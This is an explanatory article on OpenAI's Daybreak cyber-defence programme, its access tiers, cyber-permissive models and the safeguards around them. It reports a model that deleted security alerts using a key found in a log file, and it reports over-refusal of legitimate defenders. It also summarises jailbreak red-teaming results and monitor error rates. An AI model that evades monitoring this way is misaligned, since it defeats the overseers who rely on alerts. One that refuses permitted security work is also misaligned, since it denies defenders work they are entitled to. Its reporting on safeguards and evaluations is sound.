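# OpenAI's Daybreak expansion of August 2026: two access tiers and the GPT-5.6-Cyber model

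## Security work that serves attack and defence, and how AI models are restricted

OpenAI's Daybreak programme supplies AI models and tools to people who defend computer systems. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI split it into two access tiers. On the broader tier, Daybreak Blue, approved defenders use general-purpose models with fewer filters. On the higher tier, Daybreak Red, they use models that OpenAI trains specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also introduced the newest of these specialised models, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is hard for a developer to give defenders a model that finds and exploits software flaws without also giving it to attackers, because both groups ask for much the same things.

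Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several companies' leading models, as the companies tried to equip them without giving malicious hackers the same abilities.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical example, thousands of websites use a free, open-source program to shrink the photographs their visitors upload. The program reads the width and height recorded near the start of each image file and sets aside memory to match, but its programmers forgot to make it check those figures against the picture that follows. If the recorded size is tiny and the picture is huge, the surplus data spills into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the addresses of the instructions it will run next. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner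 does not allow. Until someone who could fix it learns about it, it is also a *zero-day*, because the programmers have had zero days to work on a fix.

A researcher who suspects the flaw usually starts with a *proof of concept*, a small demonstration that the problem is real. Here that might be a picture that crashes the program. An *exploit* makes practical use of the flaw. In this case, the researcher or a criminal arranges the surplus data so that the website's server runs commands of their choosing. Security people use the two terms loosely, and many proofs of concept are working exploits.

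A working exploit may not get an attacker very far. A careful website operator runs the photo program inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with few permissions, so an attacker who hijacks the program is still confined to the sandbox. Escaping requires another flaw, perhaps one in the operating system that gives a restricted account an administrator's permissions, which is called *privilege escalation*. An *exploit chain* uses several flaws in sequence to achieve what no single one allows. Modern browsers and operating systems rely on layered defences like these, so the ability to build exploit chains matters a great deal in judging how dangerous a model is.

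Some people run exploits with permission. In *penetration testing*, a website's owner hires specialists to attack it within agreed limits and report what they find. In *red teaming*, a team imitates a particular adversary with a specific aim, such as stealing the customer database, often without warning the staff on duty, to see whether anyone notices. AI companies have borrowed the term for attempts to break a model's safeguards.

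The researcher who found the photo flaw can follow *coordinated disclosure*, which means she reports it privately to the program's maintainers, gives them time to repair it, and publishes the details afterwards. The maintainers add the missing check and release the corrected version, the *patch*. Websites that have not updated yet are still at risk, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed, and attack them.

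The Daybreak announcement describes a real case that followed the same course. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Together, they allowed an attacker to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's sandboxes. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix under the catalogue number CVE-2026-15903.

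### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose the maintainer of the photo program pastes its code into an AI model and types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model identifies the missing check, and she writes the patch. A criminal could download the same freely available code and get the same answer with the same request. The only sign of permission in the request is the word "my", which anyone can type. OpenAI used this request as an example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February post that launched the identity-based access scheme on which it later built Daybreak's tiers. In that post, OpenAI conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

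Most knowledge and tools in security are *dual-use*, meaning they are useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guidance page for users of its coding agent Codex, lists penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence (the study of who is attacking and how) as examples.

Defenders sometimes need working exploits, so a model that could only find flaws would not do everything they need. A maintainer needs an exploit to check that her patch stops it, and a website operator may want one to test whether a sandbox contains it. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI counted exploit adaptation and malware tooling among the techniques essential for validating patches, responding to incidents and training staff. It added that the same code can be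 used for credential theft or large-scale disruption.

OpenAI has tried to draw finer lines. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model of February 2026, OpenAI sorted security requests into classes:

- *Low-risk dual use* covers legitimate or educational work that someone could plausibly misuse. A student who asks how a memory overflow works belongs here.
- *High-risk dual use* covers complex exploitation, vulnerability research by autonomous agents, mass scanning and the use of attack tools against well-protected systems, provided that nobody steals data, deploys malware or destroys anything. Setting an agent to comb the photo program for flaws would qualify.
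- *Harmful actions* are unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, including credential theft and chained exploitation. Running the exploit chain against a stranger's website is one.

The scheme sorts many requests well enough, but it is less reliable at the boundary of harmful actions, because that boundary depends on who owns the target and whether the owner agreed. A hired tester who runs the chain against a client's website may type exactly what an intruder would.

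### Three places to restrict a model

A developer can put restrictions in the model itself, in software around it, or in the rules about who gets an account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each rating requires. It covers all three kinds of restriction, under the names robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access.

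Developers can train a model to normally decline certain requests. This **trained refusal** is part of the model, so it persists whatever filters surround it. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk security questions in full and to "safe-complete" high-risk ones, which means helping as much as possible while leaving out the dangerous part.

The model can judge a request only from the conversation, which consists of the code, the instructions and whatever users say about themselves. It can recognise a plain request to steal passwords, but it cannot verify that a user maintains the photo program. If it takes such claims at face value, criminals will make them too, but if it disregards them, it turns the real maintainer away. Attackers also look for *jailbreaks*, ways of wording or staging a request that get round the model's training. OpenAI's *Path to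 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose flagship of July 2026 on which OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, refused 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests.

Trained refusals are hard to remove for a single customer, because the developer generally has to train another version of the model. OpenAI did build some adjustment into GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses more when an account looks risky. Even with its filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol declined some requests, such as penetration testing of live systems, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to reduce those refusals. A model that refuses fewer security requests than the general model it is built on is called a *cyber-permissive model*.

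A *system-level filter* is software that screens requests and outputs and can block them, separately from the model's own decision to answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used two stages. A fast classifier checked whether a passage concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model classified the type of request to determine whether the response was safe to show the user. OpenAI also used the results to send some risky traffic to a weaker model and to track suspicious behaviour on each account. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity as it runs.

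Filters have two advantages over trained refusals. A company can switch them off for one customer and leave them on for everyone else, and it can combine their findings over time. Requests to examine the login pages of forty unrelated companies can be suspicious even when each request reveals little by itself. But neither the filter nor the model has access to the contract that makes a penetration test lawful.

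The published error rates show how rough the sorting is. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between low and high risk. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts that experts had labelled high-risk or harmful, and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were correctly flagged. For the model's responses, the two figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. Because the test cases were chosen to be hard, these rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic. They also reflect OpenAI's decision to tune the monitor to catch as much as it could, accepting that it would sometimes block harmless work.

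OpenAI's red teamers still got past this safeguard. In 1,375 hours, they submitted 21 general-purpose jailbreaks, of which six worked on all six test prompts and another 14 on at least four. OpenAI did not consider this a reason to hold back the launch, given its other safeguards. It has since tightened its filters. OpenAI reported that those on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and acknowledged that they could get in the way of benign users.

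The developer can also limit who gets an account by checking applicants' identity and employer and having them attest that their work is authorised. These checks provide some evidence, which a conversation alone cannot, that the woman who says she maintains the photo program does maintain it. They also link her later activity to her name.

The developer learns about the person this way, before the work starts. An approved penetration tester may have permission to attack one company's servers but not another's. An employee may later turn to crime, or a thief may take over the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers who use its models, states that approval governs access to models and does not configure the customer's tools, environment or scope of work. OpenAI tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to review each action against the approved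 scope. It had also said of GPT-5.3-Codex that users with trusted access who frequently sought help with harmful actions could lose access to the most capable models.

For each plausible known route from a malicious user to severe harm, the framework requires OpenAI to show that at least one kind of restriction, or some combination, deals with the risk. Not every kind has to be at full strength, so OpenAI can loosen filters and refusals for a chosen group of people if it has good enough reason to trust the group. Daybreak relies on this, so its safety depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks applicants.

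### The High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than a break-in at one photo-sharing website would cause.

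A model counts as *High* if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", whose owners have already closed off the easy ways in, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The concern is mostly that familiar kinds of attack would become cheaper and more frequent.

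A model can also reach *Critical* by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, end to end, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI reserves the rating for a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent".

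Both ratings measure a model's capability, regardless of its willingness to help. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract. Training a model to refuse less therefore does not by itself raise its rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, below Critical, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company can also apply a rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated that model as the first High one in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although it had no definitive evidence.

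If a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it with security controls of a set standard, including strict limits on which staff can access it. Before releasing the model outside the company, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before using it on a large scale internally, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model causing harm without a malicious user. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, so a programme to help defenders fits the policy as well as the company's commercial interests.

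OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses them, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If it does, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

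A Critical rating also requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never means to release the model. Under the policy, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, which makes the rule less restrictive than it sounds. The 2025 text does not contain the standard, and OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

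On 18 August 2026, with preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Two weeks later, when OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model, it still used the two conditions from 2025.

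## From identity checks to Daybreak, February to June 2026

OpenAI began training its models specifically on cyber safety with GPT-5.2, in late 2025. Professionals who wanted help imitating an attacker or taking malware apart could run into restrictions meant to stop criminals. By June 2026, how the models responded to such requests depended heavily on whose account they came from.

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI promised in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* to create a trusted access programme that would give people working on cyberdefence "tiered access to enhanced capabilities". Its models were improving quickly at *capture-the-flag* challenges, where a player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of text. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach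 the High rating, but it had not yet decided which capabilities to offer everyone and which to restrict.

Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it still rated below High, and opened a small pilot. According to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), the pilot was by invitation only. Individuals needed a record of responsible vulnerability disclosure, and organisations needed a clear professional use for the models.

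### The first model treated as High

GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). His description was firmer than the system card, in which OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution.

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an operation from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It chose a test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications to measure consistency, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The large gain came on Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that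 the model has to attack end to end. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

In one of the three scenarios it failed, the model at first got further than OpenAI had intended. It had set off too many alerts to finish the task, so it searched the machine, found a key in a log file, and used it to enter the alerting system and delete the alerts. OpenAI closed that route, and the model did not complete the repaired version.

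No earlier model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. The company regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it had reasons for doubt. A scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks were tidier and less well defended than a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also ran the model on CyScenarioBench, its own test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations, and the model solved none of the challenges. This evidence fits the caution in the system card better than Altman's post.

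### Identity as a condition of access

Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) began the same day. At first, anyone logged in to an OpenAI account could use the security abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex by default, subject to monitoring. People who frequently used the high-risk abilities had to verify their identity to keep access to them. OpenAI wrote in its guidance for Codex users that its goal was for "very few users" to need to join TAC.

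There were three ways in:

- An individual could verify online. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes the check as a photograph of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processes.
- A business could ask its OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team.
- Researchers who needed more capable or more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme.

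The first two routes mainly protected people's access to a model that was already generally available. Only the route that required an invitation led to different models.

TAC covered penetration testing, red teaming, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering malware, cryptographic research and studying how attackers evade detection. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission, and OpenAI continued to monitor members. The company acknowledged that its identity-checking vendor could fail and that banned users could return under new identities.

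Alongside TAC, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, which pay for access to its models through a programming interface. It sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

People outside TAC were most likely to notice the new safeguards through *rerouting*. When OpenAI's automated monitors flagged a request as high-risk, they could send it to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber work, instead of blocking it. Suppose the maintainer of the photo program from the earlier example asks Codex to attack her own patch with hundreds of malformed images. If the monitors flag her request, GPT-5.2 answers it, just as it would if a criminal sent the same request.

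This does less harm than a refusal when the flag is a mistake, but it is harder to notice because the user may see only that the answers have become worse.

According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a practitioner's guide (Vaughan, 2026), a single flag reroutes only one request, but repeated flags can lead OpenAI to restrict the whole account. GPT-5.2 then answers every request until the user verifies through TAC or the restriction lifts. A developer whose ordinary work resembles an attack could therefore lose the better model for unrelated work too.

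OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Vaughan points to dozens of false positives that users reported on Codex's GitHub page. Both can be true, because the error rate of a widely used product is hard to judge from a few dozen complaints.

Poor notification made the errors worse. At launch, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program told users when rerouting had happened, and OpenAI promised to add the message elsewhere within days. On 12 February, a paying subscriber posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News. The subscriber had noticed Codex slowing down, switched on its logs and found GPT-5.2 named as the model that had replied. A follow-up seems to report the same problem on an account that had passed the identity check. This is one anonymous complaint, but it fits OpenAI's description of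 how the system worked.

The monitoring also let dangerous material through. Besides testing the reasoning monitor with jailbreaks, OpenAI had red teamers spend 2,151 hours looking for requests and answers that the monitor should have blocked. They submitted 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132. Loosening the monitor to spare developers would have let more through, so OpenAI used identity checks to relieve the people the monitor caught most often. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which would limit the effect of each false alarm.

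### Thousands of defenders and the first permissive variant

On 14 April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding TAC to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. In February it had hoped few people would need to join, but it now also planned to use membership to distribute stronger tools.

It gave three principles for the programme:

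- *Democratised access* means making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, and using objective criteria, such as identity checks, to decide who can have the more advanced ones.
- *Iterative deployment* means releasing systems with care, learning how people use and attack them, and updating models and safeguards accordingly.
- *Ecosystem resilience* covers support for defenders in general, including grants, contributions to open-source security and Codex Security, an AI agent that looks for flaws in a customer's code and proposes repairs.

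The first principle is the hardest to keep. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted to automate more of the approval process. An automatic identity check suits that aim quite well, but OpenAI still chose among applicants for the highest tiers. Willison, who found the announcement difficult to follow, noted that anyone who wanted the best tools had to fill in a further application on a Google form. This did not seem to him very different from how rivals restricted their models.

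The best tool on offer was GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first cyber-permissive variant that OpenAI released under its own name. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. It refused legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4 and could also help with *binary reverse engineering*, the analysis of compiled software.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Most commercial software and much malware are distributed only as binaries. An analyst who reverse engineers a binary uses its instructions to work out what the program does. If the photo program were a commercial product, a website operator could use GPT-5.4-Cyber to look for the missing size check without the source code. The operator could also use it to find out whether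 a suspicious update contained malware. Attackers can use the same skill to search for flaws in products whose source code is private.

OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reports that a few hundred users would get access first, before the expansion to thousands. Three days after the announcement, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that OpenAI had named the first TAC participants, including security researchers, software security groups and large companies.

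OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers with *zero data retention*, meaning that it does not store their requests or the model's answers. These customers may have good reasons for secrecy, since attackers could exploit an unpatched flaw if they learned of it. But OpenAI relies on monitoring use of a permissive model to catch users it should not have approved. It had the same concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know little about the user or the purpose of the work. A defender might therefore have to give up some confidentiality to get fewer refusals.

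### Three access levels and three kinds of answer

OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, in late April. On 7 May it set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Everyone had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved members of TAC had the same model with fewer refusals from the filters. A smaller group, initially defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, could try a preview of a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

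OpenAI showed how the levels differed by submitting the same requests at different levels. The first request was for a proof of concept, with a working exploit and written instructions, for a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. React's developers had disclosed the flaw and released a fix months earlier. A defender could want the exploit to check that the fix had worked.

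With default GPT-5.5, a filter could stop the chat, suggest rephrasing and point the user to TAC. Alternatively, the model could answer without the exploit and offer safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions or rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs. With TAC, GPT-5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable server to practise on, wrote the exploit, ran both and documented the steps.

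The second request was to run the exploit against a live website, identified only by a placeholder address. GPT-5.5 with TAC declined and offered to help the user check and update systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it on a vulnerable service on the local machine, where it succeeded.

So a TAC member could already get a working exploit, and the upper two levels differed mainly in whether they allowed its use on a live system. The second request, as OpenAI printed it, contained no evidence that anyone had authorised the test, but GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted it. OpenAI therefore had to rely on its vetting and monitoring to keep intruders out.

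These were demonstrations, and OpenAI gave no refusal rates for a larger set of requests. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had met persistent refusals when using the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview.

A stolen account with this access would be valuable to a criminal. From 1 June, OpenAI required individual members who used its most capable and permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems had equivalent protection.

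### More permissive, but hardly more capable

OpenAI said it had trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive on security tasks and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Consistent with this, the two models scored almost the same on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* gives the company's scores as 81.9% for the preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

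GPT-5.5 could already write the React exploit, as the TAC example showed, and training a model to accept more requests does not necessarily teach it new techniques. The change could still help a great deal if the model had often refused a tester's requests, since even a model with high benchmark scores is no help with tasks it declines.

OpenAI benefited too, because it could watch how a small group used a model with fewer refusals before also making it better at finding flaws. The company recommended GPT-5.5 with TAC to most defenders and described GPT-5.5-Cyber as a way to study specialised work with partners, under stronger verification and monitoring.

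SoftwareReviews suspected a second motive for the modest presentation. OpenAI's chart included Claude Opus 4.7, from its rival Anthropic, at 73.1%, but left out Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos, which had scored 83%.

### Daybreak's launch on 11 May

OpenAI launched Daybreak in a post on X dated 11 May 2026, four days after the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reproduces the post. Other coverage followed on 12 May, including The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026). Both outlets presented the programme as an answer to Anthropic.

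Daybreak kept the three levels of access listed in the announcement of 7 May, according to the programme's page, OpenAI's *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*. It put them under one name with Codex Security and a group of partner companies. Its stated aim was to make software "resilient by design" by having developers look for weaknesses while they write the code instead of waiting for someone to report them.

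Codex Security does much of this work. For the photo program, it would first build a *threat model*, an account of what an attacker might want and how they might get in, most obviously through uploaded images. It would then trace an image through the code, test a suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and propose a patch for the maintainer to review. This requires a model that can keep working through many steps, rather than just explain a bug.

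Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, said in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed more useful for finding bugs, proposing patches, running tests and trying again across real codebases. He thought this kind of work mattered more than benchmark gains.

TAC continued as part of the new programme. On a June help page, OpenAI called TAC "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak", meaning that Daybreak was the name for what OpenAI offered defenders, and TAC's rules determined who could use each part.

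### The full GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 22 June OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained to be more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the announcement of that day, reports two results that are easy to confuse:

- **CyberGym** measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. In the photo program's case, this would be like telling the model about the missing size check and asking for an image that crashes the program. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.
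- **SEC-bench Pro** measures whether a model can discover vulnerabilities in complex software over a long stretch of work and produce proofs of concept for them. Here the model would have to find the missing check before it could make the image. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, against 63.1%.

The model's failure rate on CyberGym fell from 18.2% to 14.4%, a drop of about a fifth. Its failure rate on SEC-bench Pro fell by slightly less than a fifth. These are useful gains, and much larger than the 0.1-point difference between the preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reported an improvement on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. The SEC-bench Pro result is probably the best indication of what the model could do for a maintainer, who usually does not know where the flaw is.

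By then OpenAI thought the main difficulty was fixing flaws rather than finding them. Its models could report vulnerabilities faster than people could check the reports and repair the software, so it wanted to speed up patching. It said Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check had counted over 500,000. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because a person looked at each case. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws were serious.

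Most defenders still did not need the specialised model, and OpenAI continued to recommend that they start with GPT-5.5 with TAC and Codex Security. It said this combination had helped defenders find and confirm flaws in browsers such as Firefox and Safari and in operating systems such as OpenBSD and FreeBSD. OpenAI also started a partner programme that let security companies use GPT-5.5 with TAC in their own products, and Patch the Planet, which pays experts to help open-source maintainers fix flaws.

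### Governments as users and testers

Governments were joining the programme at the same time. In its June announcement, OpenAI said it had set up TAC partnerships within the past month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It separately described a growing partnership with the United Kingdom on cybersecurity, testing and evaluation. The announcement did not include the terms or specify which models each government could use, so it reveals little about how officials were using TAC.

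OpenAI was working to carry out a recent executive order and related industry standards with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced models, was testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before deployment. OpenAI gave no results from those tests in June.

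In the February system card, OpenAI reported that CAISI's security specialists had run automated tests on GPT-5.3-Codex and used the model to find previously unknown bugs in both open-source and closed-source software. The model was still producing new findings after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For OpenAI, this supported the case for giving such models to defenders, but a patient attacker with money could get similar results.

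Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards on the same model. In about ten hours of manual work, its staff developed a jailbreak that needed only a single user message. With up to 200 attempts per item, it succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden cyber requests OpenAI supplied. Repeated attempts gave OpenAI's account-level monitoring more chances to notice them. Still, ten hours is not long, and the result helps explain why OpenAI wanted to know who its users were as well as what they typed.

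OpenAI also planned to work with operators of critical infrastructure, such as government networks, on safeguards suited to their systems. Companies would give OpenAI identifying details of the systems they run or protect, which it would use to recognise harmful activity involving those systems. An identity check on a user cannot establish who owns the system being targeted. The details companies supply might help establish this, but only for organisations that take part.

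### How the levels became tiers

OpenAI kept this arrangement when it introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, and it placed GPT-5.5-Cyber in Red. Its November help page listed nearly the same intended uses for Blue that OpenAI had given for GPT-5.5 with TAC in June, plus incident response. By then GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to organisations that already had access, and OpenAI planned to remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

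The correspondence is close, but the new tiers apply to a range of models, while each of the earlier levels applied to one.

| Access level, May to June 2026 | Typical security work | Counterpart from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Secure code review, threat modelling, ordinary patching | Standard use, outside both tiers |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, patch validation | Daybreak Blue |
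| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Daybreak Red |

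## GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and the Astra warning, July to 7 August 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol became broadly available in July 2026, along with two smaller models, Terra and Luna. A month later, OpenAI offered Sol with fewer filters in Daybreak Blue and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on Sol. The risk of loosening these restrictions depended on what Sol could do in an attack and how well the restrictions had been working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, has evidence on both.

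### High, but below Critical

OpenAI rated all three models High for cybersecurity. It had never before given a High rating in any category to the smaller models in a family.

OpenAI had replaced its old capture-the-flag challenges with 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7% on them, which put it above OpenAI's threshold for High, but that score is too near the maximum to show how close Sol was to Critical.

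OpenAI looked into that with VulnLMP, its most open-ended cyber test. The model searches for flaws in real, widely used and well-defended software, including browsers, and can pursue many leads at once for days. A crash counts only as a lead until the model produces reproducible evidence that the flaw affects security and a separate verifier confirms it.

Sol found credible memory errors and used some of them to gain partial control of the program. One of these was a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only turned into a crash. But Sol never produced a complete, working exploit chain. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement. Sol searched widely enough but had trouble choosing which leads to pursue in depth and turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

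The decision against a Critical rating rests largely on that failure, which is weaker evidence than a success would be. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests set only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

Irregular, the outside laboratory that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, also tested Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol is slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol solved seven of 11 scenarios on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. FrontierCyber uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges, but none of the nine in the hardest group.

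Sol's success rate was about 10%, and each success was a break-in to a product in use at the time. Sol found zero-days in a popular database system and in several current phone models. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws, so much of this ability was already on the market before July.

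### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Sol before its release. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

The attacker's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and reverse engineer software. An attempt counts as complete only if the model finishes every step.

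Sol completed seven of its 10 attempts. OpenAI's system card reports two completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. With only 10 attempts, each success changes the rate by ten percentage points, so the size of Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six.

The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone gave it access and told it to attack. On a second range called Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of 10 attempts but never finished.

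An undefended network is hardly the "reasonably hardened" target in OpenAI's definition of High. The zero-days that Irregular reported better fit the definition's alternative condition, which a model meets by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

### How the safeguards fit together

OpenAI designed Sol's cyber safeguards with three disasters in mind: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. It also wanted to stop small groups with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems.

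OpenAI reasoned that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new trick each time will make slow and expensive progress, so the safeguards do not have to stop every exchange. The company worried most about a *universal jailbreak*, which works on many different forbidden requests with little adjustment.

Suppose a criminal outside Trusted Access for Cyber asks Sol to comb the photo program from the earlier example for flaws and chain them into an attack on live websites. The request meets several obstacles:

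1. Sol may refuse. OpenAI's policy allows security education, debugging and searches for flaws that a person leads. It forbids advanced malware and the most dangerous dual-use work, such as chained exploitation of other people's live systems, and OpenAI trained Sol to follow it.
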